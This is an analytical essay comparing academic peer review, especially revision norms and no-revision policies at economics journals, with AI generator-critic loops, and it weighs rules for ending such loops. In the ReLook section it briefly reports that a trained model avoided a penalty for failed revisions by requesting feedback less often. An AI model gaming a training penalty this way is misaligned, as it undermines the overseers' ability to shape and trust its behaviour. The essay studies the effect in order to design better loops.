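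That result counts against the theory's central claim. But Ellison points out that citations and position may have become better or worse measures of an idea's quality over time, so they may not be comparable across decades. The case for drifting norms still rests largely on the failure of other explanations. The model shows that demands for revision can grow for decades even if critics don't improve and papers don't get worse, but not that this happened in economics.

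### Whether the extra revision improves papers

Long reviews could be worthwhile if they led to better papers. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2024) looked for evidence of this in citations. Three of the top five economics journals gave them the full review history of 241 articles published in 2012 and 2013. Editors had accepted 27% of these articles after one revision, 51% after two and 22% after three or four (two articles took four).

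Economics journals had not become any faster since Ellison's study. Four of the top five, and one other leading journal, still took more than two years on average to accept a paper. Three leading journals in political science and psychology averaged just over one year, and two in the natural sciences averaged about six months. The averages in economics were slightly higher in 2020.

Articles that went through a second revision received more citations than those accepted after one. The benefit of a third revision was less clear. After Hadavand and colleagues adjusted for differences between the three journals, neither advantage was quite statistically significant for the average article, but an extra revision was associated with significantly more citations for the median article.

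However, among articles with the same number of revisions, those whose authors took longer to revise received fewer citations. Authors' time also accounted for most of the difference between fast and slow papers. Papers near the middle in total time spent about 10 months with their authors and 10 with the journal, while the slowest tenth spent 26 months with their authors and 18 with the journal.

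This may help reconcile the result with Ellison's finding that highly cited papers had shorter reviews. His measure combined the number of revisions with the time each one took, and the two seem to be related to later citations in opposite ways.

Neither relationship establishes that revision made a difference, because editors did not assign revisions at random. They may have asked for more revision when a paper seemed important enough to be worth the effort, and such papers would have attracted more citations anyway. Or they may have asked for more from weaker papers, in which case the figures understate the benefit. The data also leave out every paper that the journals rejected after revision. Citations measure attention, so a referee can catch a serious error without increasing a paper's citations.

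Theoretical papers needed fewer revisions than others, and those that went through a third revision were not cited more. Hadavand and colleagues suggest that a theoretical result is often clearly right or wrong at submission, so the main question is whether it is important enough. By the same reasoning, we would expect AI loops to finish sooner when an outside check can settle whether the draft is correct.

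Vale (2015), in *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology*, measured the growth of demands more directly by comparing papers from 1984 and 2014 in leading journals. The later papers contained two to four times as much experimental data. Graduate students at his university also took more than a year longer to publish their first paper as lead author. But better equipment makes data easier to collect, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from referees.

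Researchers can see more closely what revision changes by comparing preprints, which authors post before journal review, with the published versions. In *Comparing Quality of Reporting Between Preprints and Peer-Reviewed Articles in the Biomedical Literature*, Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020) checked whether papers reported items such as sample sizes and statistical methods. Published versions reported about five percentage points more of these items than their own preprints did. The improvement is real but small, and it concerns reporting rather than the soundness of the research.

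In *Tracking Changes Between Preprint Posting and Journal Publication During a Pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) found that the conclusions in the abstract changed between preprint and publication for 7.2% of papers unrelated to COVID-19 and 17.2% of papers about it. Most of these changes did not alter the main message, and the number of figure panels and tables hardly changed.

These papers had moved from preprint to publication quickly, so they probably needed less revision than most. Authors also know what referees will demand and may add the extra material before they post a preprint. Ellison suspected this happened in economics, where even first drafts had more references and extensions than published papers from the early 1970s. Comparing a preprint with the published version misses any revisions made in advance, and so misses some of the burden and benefit of strict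 review.

### AI critics in journal review

AI can critique papers or reviews in this process. The largest experiment so far used it for reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, ran a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Their system checked reviewers' drafts for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, then suggested improvements that the reviewers could ignore.

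The system sent feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, after automated tests had filtered out unreliable suggestions. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. In blind comparisons, researchers judged the updated reviews more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions afterwards.

This system does a similar job to meta-verification. If a reviewer asks for a particular comparison instead of writing "the experiments are weak", the author knows what to do and both can later agree on whether it was done, so the objection should be easier to settle.

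However, the updated reviews were also about 80 words longer on average. The extra words may save a round of revision if they explain an existing objection, or add one if they make new demands. The measures of review quality can't distinguish these effects, because a longer, more specific review will usually seem more informative either way. The trial shows that AI feedback changes what reviewers write, but not whether papers improve more or reviews finish sooner.

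AI critics that read the papers themselves raise a harder problem for editors. If these critics do as well on journal submissions as OSVerify did on OpenAI's preprints, editors will receive confirmed objections to a large share of papers that deserve publication. Editors will then need to decide which objections an author must resolve before acceptance, as editors did in 1960 when they accepted a paper and left the remaining changes until afterwards.

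AI also lets authors polish their papers with less effort. In Ellison's model, if an AI tool adds 0.2 to the polish of every paper with no extra work by the author, the acceptance threshold rises from about 0.504 to 0.604, because the journal still has room for only 30% of papers. The higher threshold exactly cancels the benefit, so authors divide their time as before, doing just as much revision, and the editor accepts the same papers.

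In practice, the tool would help some authors more than others, and readers may value the extra polish. An AI that also improved ideas, or found errors that both authors and referees would have missed, could make the published papers much better. Still, the model suggests that making each revision easier won't necessarily reduce the total effort authors spend on revision.

### Where AI loops differ from journals

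Journals have limited space, but most generator-critic loops don't limit how many drafts can pass. A verifier usually compares each draft with a fixed standard, so one draft can pass without displacing another. If the threshold in Ellison's example stayed at 0.504 and authors divided their time as before, the free polish would raise the share of papers that pass from 30% to 54%. Better revision should therefore help an AI loop finish, while at a journal it may only raise the standard for acceptance. Systems that rank many drafts and keep the best are more like journals, but developers can add computing power more easily than an editor can add pages.

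Ellison's drift also depends on authors becoming referees. They learn what to demand from the reports they receive on their own papers, and a profession's standard changes as these lessons spread. An AI critic that stays the same throughout a run can't adopt a stricter standard this way. If it raises more objections in later rounds, we should look first for false alarms, trivial objections and faults that revision has introduced.

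Standards could still drift from one generation of critics to the next. A critic trained on published reviews may learn the field's customs along with its knowledge. One trained on preferences between critiques may learn to be thorough in ways that don't help, as Yu and colleagues' critic seems to have done. A reward for winning a judge's votes, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' debates, can affect a critic much as the wish to impress an editor affects a referee.

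Authors have a strong career incentive to comply with referees' requests. In Ellison's model, authors care about publication first and leisure second, so they make any revision that could improve their chances of acceptance. Real authors can also argue with a referee, or withdraw a paper and send it to another journal. A generator has no career to protect, but it may comply even more readily, since it often makes whatever change the critic requests unless it is instructed to judge the objection first.

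Finally, in the model, revision can add polish but can't change the main idea. This is often a fair approximation for a journal article, because the author has settled on the question and the method before submitting. An AI generator can abandon its whole approach between rounds, so it can escape a stall in a way that few journal authors can. But it can also discard a sound argument in response to a false alarm, which an author who has spent years on a paper is unlikely to do.

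## Rules that bring a review to an end

A loop with an imperfect critic needs an acceptance rule that can end the review while the critic still has objections. Some rules limit which objections can block a draft, some discard revisions that make it worse, and others limit the number of rounds. Journals have adopted several of these rules, but few researchers have measured their effects.

### Separating essential objections from optional ones

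Siemroth (2024), in *Economics Peer-Review*, proposes that referees divide their comments into essential and optional, with at most three essential ones. Referees often separate major comments from minor ones, but an author can't safely ignore a minor comment if the referee might hold it against the paper. Under Siemroth's rule, the referee explicitly promises not to penalize the paper if the author ignores an optional comment. Siemroth reports that Econometrica's 2023 guidelines for referees include both the division and the limit of three.

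A limit of three objections mainly reduces trivial ones. Siemroth suggests that referees think a report should run to at least four pages, so a referee with two real concerns turns them into ten to please the editor. With two or three referees, the author may have to answer 20 or 30 suggestions. The limit removes the reason for padding, but it does less to prevent false alarms, because a referee can also be wrong about an essential point.

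Other journals try to fix the conditions for acceptance in advance. Theoretical Economics tells referees who recommend a revision to give sufficient conditions for publication, and to avoid requesting new material unless it would change the paper qualitatively. Economic Inquiry's *Journal Policies* encourage editors to explain as clearly as possible what a revision must achieve. Siemroth also discusses a binding version, in which the editor lists the required changes and must accept the paper if the author makes them. This would stop referees from adding demands in later rounds, but the editor would have to accept the paper even if the revision exposed a new problem.

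These policies and proposals have no measured results. Siemroth acknowledges that comprehensive evidence on such reforms is often missing, and doubts that individual journals' appeals for restraint will change much unless the profession's norms change. An AI developer can at least change a critic's instructions directly.

To see the benefits and drawbacks of the limit of three, suppose a program adds up each customer's payments for the month and emails the customer the total. The program has five serious faults. The critic finds four of them and also raises two false alarms and four trivial objections, for ten objections in all. It labels five of the ten essential and ranks those five in the order shown.

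| Objection | What it really is | Every essential objection blocks | At most three block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds refunds instead of subtracting them | Serious fault | Revise | Revise |
| Leaves out the last day of the month | Serious fault | Revise | Revise |
| Merges customers who share a name | Serious fault | Revise | Revise |
| Never retries a failed email | Serious fault | Revise | Waive |
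| Crashes if there are no payments | False alarm | Revise | Waive |
| Ignores foreign currencies, which the company doesn't accept | False alarm | Waive | Waive |
| Has an unclear variable name | Trivial | Waive | Waive |
| Has two functions that could be one | Trivial | Waive | Waive |
| Has a spelling mistake in a comment | Trivial | Waive | Waive |
| Could run slightly faster | Trivial | Waive | Waive |

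Both rules miss the fifth fault, which is that the program sends some totals to out-of-date addresses. With the inputs of the fault-balance model, each attempted repair succeeds 80% of the time and each change adds 0.2 new faults on average. One round then has these expected results:

| Rule | Changes | Faults repaired | Faults added | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every objection blocks | 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
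| Every essential objection blocks | 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| At most three block | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Under the limit of three, a real fault goes unfixed, but fewer faults remain than under a rule where every objection blocks. That advantage depends on how likely small changes are to break something. If the four trivial changes were only a quarter as likely to do so, acting on all ten objections would leave 3.2 faults, the same number as the limit of three.

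The limit also depends on how the critic ranks its findings. If the critic ranked the false alarm about a crash above one of its three leading faults, the generator would repair only 1.6 faults, and 4.0 would remain. The critics that Yang, He and colleagues tested ranked their findings well, but each change had only one known bug, so the result is weaker evidence for a draft with several serious faults.

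Siemroth suggests that rejection may be appropriate anyway for a paper with more than three serious problems. An AI loop could similarly ask for a fresh draft. It could also apply the limit separately to each round, which would let the critic raise the failed emails again in round two. That would waive fewer real faults, but the critic could keep the loop going indefinitely by raising three objections at a time.

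### A limit is not a quota

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, studied ways to make a model's answers more consistent for industrial work, such as diagnosing faults in heating systems. One of their methods originally answered the same prompt repeatedly until two answers in a row were similar enough, or until it had produced five. They warn that similar answers aren't necessarily correct. The revised method has the model name exactly three flaws in its draft, which gives the procedure a definite stopping point.

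A quota of exactly three objections guarantees that the critique ends, but it prevents the critic from reporting that a draft is sound. Because the number of objections is fixed, it gives no information about the draft. All three must be false or trivial if the draft has no faults, and the critic must leave out at least seven faults if it has ten.

A single critique with a quota may still be useful to someone who wants three ideas for improvement, but in a repeated loop the quota keeps introducing faults. Suppose the critic finds every real fault and fills the rest of its quota of three with false alarms. With the same inputs as before, a sound draft gains 0.6 faults in the first round because the generator makes three unnecessary changes. The draft eventually settles at 0.75 faults, and the critic still raises three objections per round. If the instruction were "at most three", the same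 critic would approve the sound draft immediately.

Self-critique prompts can have a similar effect without naming a number. SHL0MS (2026) argues in *Autoreason* that a critic asked to find problems almost always reports some, even when a document is good. The critic's instructions should therefore allow "no essential objections" as an answer.

### Objections to text that has not changed

A critic that rereads the whole draft in every round can object in round five to a sentence it accepted in round one. One possible rule is that after the first round, the critic may comment only on the changes and on whether they resolve earlier objections. This reduces trivial objections and false alarms in later rounds, while still letting the critic catch problems that revisions introduce.

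When a rule bars the critic from raising new objections to unchanged text after the first round, any fault it misses in that round stays in the draft unless the generator happens to change that passage. If the first draft has ten faults, a critic with a recall of 0.5 misses five of them, while one with a recall of 0.9 misses only one. The rule is therefore much safer with a stronger critic, provided that the critic reads the whole draft carefully the first time.

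The idea has not been tested directly, and some cases from mathematics count against a strict version. The early draft of the Manin constant proof had passed 12 rounds of review when OSVerify found an error in it. A complete bar on late objections could have left that error in the proof. Barring only trivial late objections would avoid this problem, since a missed spelling mistake does little harm. A change in one place can also make unchanged text wrong elsewhere, for example when a new definition invalidates an old lemma. The critic needs to be able to raise such a conflict even if the lemma's wording is the same.

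### Keeping a revision only if it scores higher

A loop can compare each revision with the draft it would replace, instead of restricting the critic. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to train a model that writes web pages. A second model looks at screenshots of each page, scores it and suggests improvements. Li and colleagues found that revisions sometimes scored lower than the previous version even when the suggestions were good.

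At first they penalized the model for these failed revisions. The model learned to avoid the penalty by asking for feedback less often. They then changed the acceptance rule, so that a revision counts only if its score is strictly higher than the best so far:

```
best = first page
repeat for each round of feedback:
    try up to 10 further revisions
    if one scores higher than best:
        best = that revision
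    else:
        stop and return best
```

This rule guards against revisions that make the output worse. If the generator responds to a false alarm or a trivial objection and the result scores lower, the loop discards it. The rule also gives the loop a stopping point when repeated attempts bring no improvement.

The guarantee applies to the scores, though, not necessarily to the pages. Li and colleagues did not score pages a second time or require a minimum improvement. Suppose ten revisions are all as good as the original, and the scores differ only by chance. The original has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest, so the loop has a 91% chance of accepting a revision that is no better. Scoring a promising revision again would catch some of these lucky results, but it would not help with a fault that the scoring model can't detect, such as a payment button that looks right but charges the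 wrong amount.

In a comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred the trained model's pages on 50 and the original model's on 20, with 30 ties. This is evidence for the training method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the acceptance rule contributed. The rule also operates only during training. Afterward, the model edits its page at most three times, with no outside critic or score. ReLook therefore shows a plausible way to stop bad revisions, but not how well the rule works when someone needs a single finished draft.

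### Giving the current draft a chance to win

Many drafts have no convenient score. The Autoreason method handles this by asking judges to compare versions. In each pass:

1. A critic lists problems in the current draft without suggesting solutions.
2. An author revises the draft to address them.
3. Another agent combines the best parts of the current draft and the revision.
4. Three judges rank the current draft, the revision and the combined version without knowing which is which.

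A version gets three points from each judge who ranks it first, two for second place and one for third. The current draft wins ties, and the loop ends when it wins two passes in a row. Each agent starts without any memory of earlier passes, so the judges have no stake in any version.

Autoreason lets its judges reject an unnecessary revision even if the critic always finds something to criticize. SHL0MS tested it on five writing tasks, such as a remote work policy, with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. All five runs stopped, after 10 to 28 passes. Seven AI judges then compared the results with those of simpler methods. Autoreason averaged 27.8 points out of 35 and won three of the five tasks. A loop that criticized and revised the draft 15 times averaged 22.4 points.

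The fact that the loop stopped is weak evidence that the draft was good. If the current draft wins each pass with probability a, independently of other passes, the average number of passes until it wins two in a row is:

```
average passes = (1 + a) / a²
```

If the judges chose at random among the three versions, *a* would be one third and the loop would stop after 12 passes on average, which is within the range SHL0MS observed. The later comparison by seven judges is better evidence, although those judges were also language models and may have shared the preferences of the judges inside the loop.

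#### When a stronger model stopped the loop from ending

With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role, the loop ran for 50 passes on one of the same tasks, designing a notification system, without stopping. The current draft won six passes, or 12%. At that rate, two wins in a row would take about 78 passes on average. The judges usually preferred the version that combined the old draft with its revision.

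The final draft came last, with 7 points out of 35, while the ordinary critique-and-revise loop scored 31. SHL0MS also had a second agent check the judges' rankings, and it consistently confirmed their preference for the combined version. Each new version seemed better than the one before, but the document got worse over many such choices. A check that compares only neighbouring versions can miss this decline.

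SHL0MS then required a new version to win by at least two points. This made the loop stop after 15 passes, but the result scored only 23 out of 49, compared with 43 for critique and revision.

Narrowing the task with tight instructions helped in one case but didn't reliably prevent stalls. When the model had to write a 500-word pitch for a startup from eight fixed facts, the loop stopped after ten passes and its pitch ranked first. The critique-and-revise loop expanded the pitch to 932 words and ranked last. But in five more runs on another short task, a policy memo, the loop with Sonnet 4.6 reached its limit of 25 passes every time.

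This is some of the most direct evidence that a better model can make a loop less likely to end. The author, the critic and the judges all changed together, so it doesn't show that a stronger critic was the cause. SHL0MS attributes the stall to the model's ability to keep producing attractive alternatives.

A loop can also stall because of a fault in the review process. In one run, the software couldn't read the rankings from one of three judges, and the loop ran for more than 11 passes without stopping. Once all three judges worked, the same draft won two passes in a row.

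#### When critique and revision did worse than one attempt

Weaker models instead made their drafts worse through repeated revision. On three writing tasks, Claude Haiku 3.5's first drafts averaged 33.7 points out of 42, but after 15 passes of critique and revision, the average fell to 16.3. One policy shrank from 331 words to 137 because the model kept deleting material without detecting what it had lost. Autoreason, with the stronger Sonnet 4 as judge, scored the full 42 points on all three tasks.

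Programming tests gave the same ordering but much smaller differences. On about 150 programming-contest problems, Haiku 3.5 solved 38% with a single pass, 35% with critique and revision, and 40% with Autoreason. SHL0MS reports no significance test for the drop from 38% to 35%, a difference of four or five problems. With Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, critique and revision scored within one percentage point of the baseline.

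The paper also reports that the harm disappeared with Haiku 4.5, which scored 61% with critique and revision and 60% with a single pass. However, the paper's appendix lists a Haiku 3.5 identifier for those runs, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.

The programming version of Autoreason had no panel of judges. It made the model analyse the problem and its failed approach before revising, then gave it the results of visible tests. Of the 53 problems that both methods failed at first, Sonnet 4 eventually solved 33 with Autoreason and 23 with separate attempts. This supports diagnosing a failure before revising, but it doesn't show whether protecting the current draft ends a review at the right time.

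### Limits on the number of rounds

A round limit is the simplest way to end a loop. It reduces the number of checks and revisions without changing the critic's objections, so it limits the damage that revision can do. In one of SHL0MS's writing tasks, the draft after 15 passes of critique and revision scored 16 points out of 21, and the draft after 90 passes scored 11. In another comparison on that task, seven judges voted six to one for Autoreason's draft from pass 15, where the rule would have stopped, over the one from pass 25. Both results come from a single task, but they agree with the experience of Preston McAfee, a former editor of two economics journals. Siemroth quotes McAfee's observation that the first revision generally improves a paper and that "it is downhill from there".

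For journals, Siemroth considers a limit of one revision, after which the editor must accept or reject the paper. Some journals already aim for this, usually without committing to it. Economic Inquiry's policies call for a final decision after the second round at the latest. Siemroth points out that authors may dislike a strict limit, since a referee who would have approved a paper after three revisions might reject it after one. The limit would then save time partly by rejecting papers that further revision could have made acceptable.

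The effect of a limit on rounds depends on what happens to a draft that reaches it with objections outstanding, so a developer has to specify that as well as the maximum number of rounds. Self-Refine returns the latest draft, so a stalled loop presents a draft as finished despite unresolved objections. A journal that rejects the paper at that point may reject a sound one. ReLook returns the best-scoring version, which protects against a bad final revision but may still accept a faulty draft. The AI co-mathematician marks the work as unfinished and warns the user.

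A short round limit also leaves more faults in the draft when the critic has low recall. In the earlier fault-balance example, a draft that started with ten faults had 2.9 left after four rounds with the weaker critic and 0.8 with the stronger one, when both raised one false alarm per round. Under a four-round limit, the loop would have returned a poor draft with the weaker critic and a fairly good one with the stronger critic.

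Requiring several approvals in a row prolongs a review, whereas a round limit shortens it. When SHL0MS reanalysed 17 Autoreason runs, 94% of the drafts that had won a single pass lost a later one. Requiring three wins left 24% of the runs unfinished, and requiring four left 47%. SHL0MS chose two as a compromise and reported that all 17 runs stopped under that rule. But one of those runs had earlier reached its limit of 30 passes, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

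### Accepting or rejecting without revision

Economic Inquiry went further and let authors opt out of revision altogether. McAfee, then the journal's editor, introduced the option in 2007. According to Economic Inquiry's *No Revisions Policy*, the editors ask referees whether it is better to publish the paper as it is or to reject it. Authors still receive the referees' reports and can correct minor problems before publication, but they don't have to.

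McAfee blamed slow publication on a cycle in which authors submit careless work because they expect referees to demand a rewrite, which gives referees more to rewrite. The option was meant to break the cycle by making the first submission count. It also makes referees evaluate the paper instead of acting as what McAfee called "anonymous co-authors".

Some critics worried about what would happen if every journal adopted the policy. McAfee replied that this was like opposing Taco Bell because it would be bad as the only restaurant (quoted in Econlib, 2010). Authors could choose between the policy and the normal process, which remained the default.

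Both tracks ran at Economic Inquiry, so Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2019) could compare them. Their paper, *Is Scholarly Refereeing Productive (at the Margin)?*, covers 829 articles that the journal published between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 160 came through the no-revisions track, 325 through the regular track with one round of refereeing, and 344 through the regular track with more than one.

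| | No-revisions track | Regular track |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions accepted | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Median wait for a first decision, accepted papers | 97 days | 97 days |
| Slowest tenth, wait for a first decision | More than 210 days | More than 230 days |
| Slowest tenth, wait for a final decision | More than 210 days | More than 512 days |

Removing the option to revise mainly protected authors from the longest reviews, and it did not make acceptance less likely. One tenth of regular-track papers took at least 17 months to reach a final decision, and a coeditor once put an article through six rounds.

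Hadavand and colleagues then compared citations, adjusting for each paper's length, subject and authors' earlier citations. They found no benefit from refereeing beyond the first round, and the no-revisions articles received more citations than the others. After further adjusting for authors' choices between tracks, they concluded overall that the two groups did not differ.

This is the best measured result for any of the journal rules, but the journal did not assign papers to tracks at random. Authors on the no-revisions track were more senior and more widely cited, and they may have chosen it for papers that needed little work. To find out whether these papers had already been revised for other journals, Hadavand and colleagues surveyed 188 authors, of whom 62% replied. They found weak evidence that no-revisions papers had received more referee reports from other journals, mostly because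 a few papers had received a great many. Some of these papers may therefore have already benefited from the kind of revision that the policy removes.

Citations are an especially crude measure at this journal, where the median article with nine years of data had only four citations. The study gives good reason to doubt that repeated refereeing makes papers more influential, but it provides little evidence about how many errors the no-revisions track lets through.

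Other outlets have adopted the idea. Siemroth lists American Economic Review: Insights, which uses the policy by default, and cites a survey in which economists overwhelmingly supported this type of journal. Their support suggests that authors would use the option, though it doesn't show that the papers are sound.

An AI loop can follow the same rule by discarding a failed draft and asking for a new one. This prevents revisions from damaging a draft and works well if the generator often produces sound drafts. Suppose 20% of drafts are sound, and a verifier passes 90% of sound drafts and 5% of faulty ones. The loop needs between four and five drafts on average, and 82% of the drafts it accepts are sound. If only 2% of drafts are sound, it needs about 15, and only 27% of accepted drafts are sound. For hard problems, where sound drafts are rare, the loop may need to revise drafts to build on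 partial progress.

### Letting an editor overrule the critics

When every referee must be satisfied, any one of them can hold up a paper. Siemroth cites the economist Bruno Frey's argument that referees effectively have a veto, which forces authors to follow all their suggestions. If an editor can overrule objections, referees no longer have that veto, even if they review papers the same way.

In Ellison's data, the editors who took over the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 1991 cut the review time almost in half, partly by judging many revisions themselves. The shorter review did not visibly harm the journal's standing, which rose during this period.

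The American Economic Review changed even more abruptly under Robert Clower, who ran it from 1982 to 1984. The average time to acceptance had been 13.5 months in 1979. In his 1982 report, Clower said that papers in the previous three issues had taken less than two months on average, and that rejected authors had waited an average of 25 days. He still used referees, and reported help from 550 of them in 1983. One author wrote that he would gladly attend Clower's hanging, but many were pleased.

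The change did not last, and by 1990 the average was over a year again. It later rose further. Ellison leaves Clower's years out of the trend he tries to explain, because the process must have been very different from the one before or after. Both cases show that long reviews were avoidable, but not how many faulty papers the faster process accepted. An editor who overrules a referee may be dismissing the only person who noticed a real mistake.

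Frey proposed a more radical division of labour, in which editors alone decide whether to publish a paper and invite referees to suggest improvements only after acceptance. Authors could ignore any suggestion they disliked. Siemroth objects that editors need referees' advice unless a paper is exactly in their own field, and that one person's decision is likely to be more erratic than a decision informed by two or three people.

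Since 2023, the biology journal eLife has published the papers it sends for review, together with the referees' reports and a short assessment by the editors. It no longer accepts or rejects papers after review, and the authors decide whether to revise. A referee's objection therefore can't block publication, and a dispute between author and referee can't stall it. Papers with serious faults do get published, but readers can see the referees' concerns beside them. The editors still choose which submissions to send for review, so the journal now makes its main decision before review.

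An AI loop can reasonably publish a draft with its unresolved objections if a person will read both. This is much less suitable if the draft is code that another program will run immediately, because a fault may do harm before anyone reads the objections.

### The case against ending early

Any rule that ends a review while objections remain may leave a serious fault in place. The strongest journal evidence for allowing extra rounds comes from Hadavand and colleagues, who linked second revisions to more citations later at three leading economics journals. Extra rounds may benefit these journals more than Economic Inquiry, since their articles attract far more attention. But slower revisions had no such advantage, so Hadavand and colleagues propose no-revision policies and limits on how long authors can take to revise and how long editors wait for slow referees. A journal can set a deadline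 for each round without reducing the number of rounds.

The mathematical cases are a stronger objection to ending reviews early. OSVerify twice found errors in proofs that other AI reviewers had passed, and one of those errors broke the proof. If a rule had ended the review before OSVerify found that error, the invalid proof would have been accepted. When other work will depend on the result, avoiding such a mistake matters more than saving a few rounds.

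Separating checking from revision answers much of this objection. A loop can stop making changes after a few rounds but keep checking the final draft, and reopen revision only if a critic finds an essential fault and a second check confirms it. Extra checks don't damage the draft as long as they don't automatically lead to changes. They do take time, and a persistent false alarm could still reopen a sound draft, so the second check has to be reliable.

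The fault-balance model also gives a rough test of whether another round of revision is worthwhile. A further round reduces the expected number of faults only if the draft has more faults than the level it would eventually settle at. That level falls as recall rises, so a critic with higher recall justifies more rounds, provided it doesn't also raise more false alarms. For the earlier critic, with a recall of 0.9 and one false alarm per round, the level was 0.37 faults. If a second check removes four out of five false alarms without discarding real objections, the level falls to 0.07.

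A loop can't apply this test directly because nobody knows exactly how many faults a draft contains, but it can use the number of confirmed essential objections in the latest round as a guide. If there are several, the draft probably has enough faults to justify another revision. If the only remaining objections are optional or unconfirmed, acting on them is more likely to do harm, so the loop can end without addressing them.
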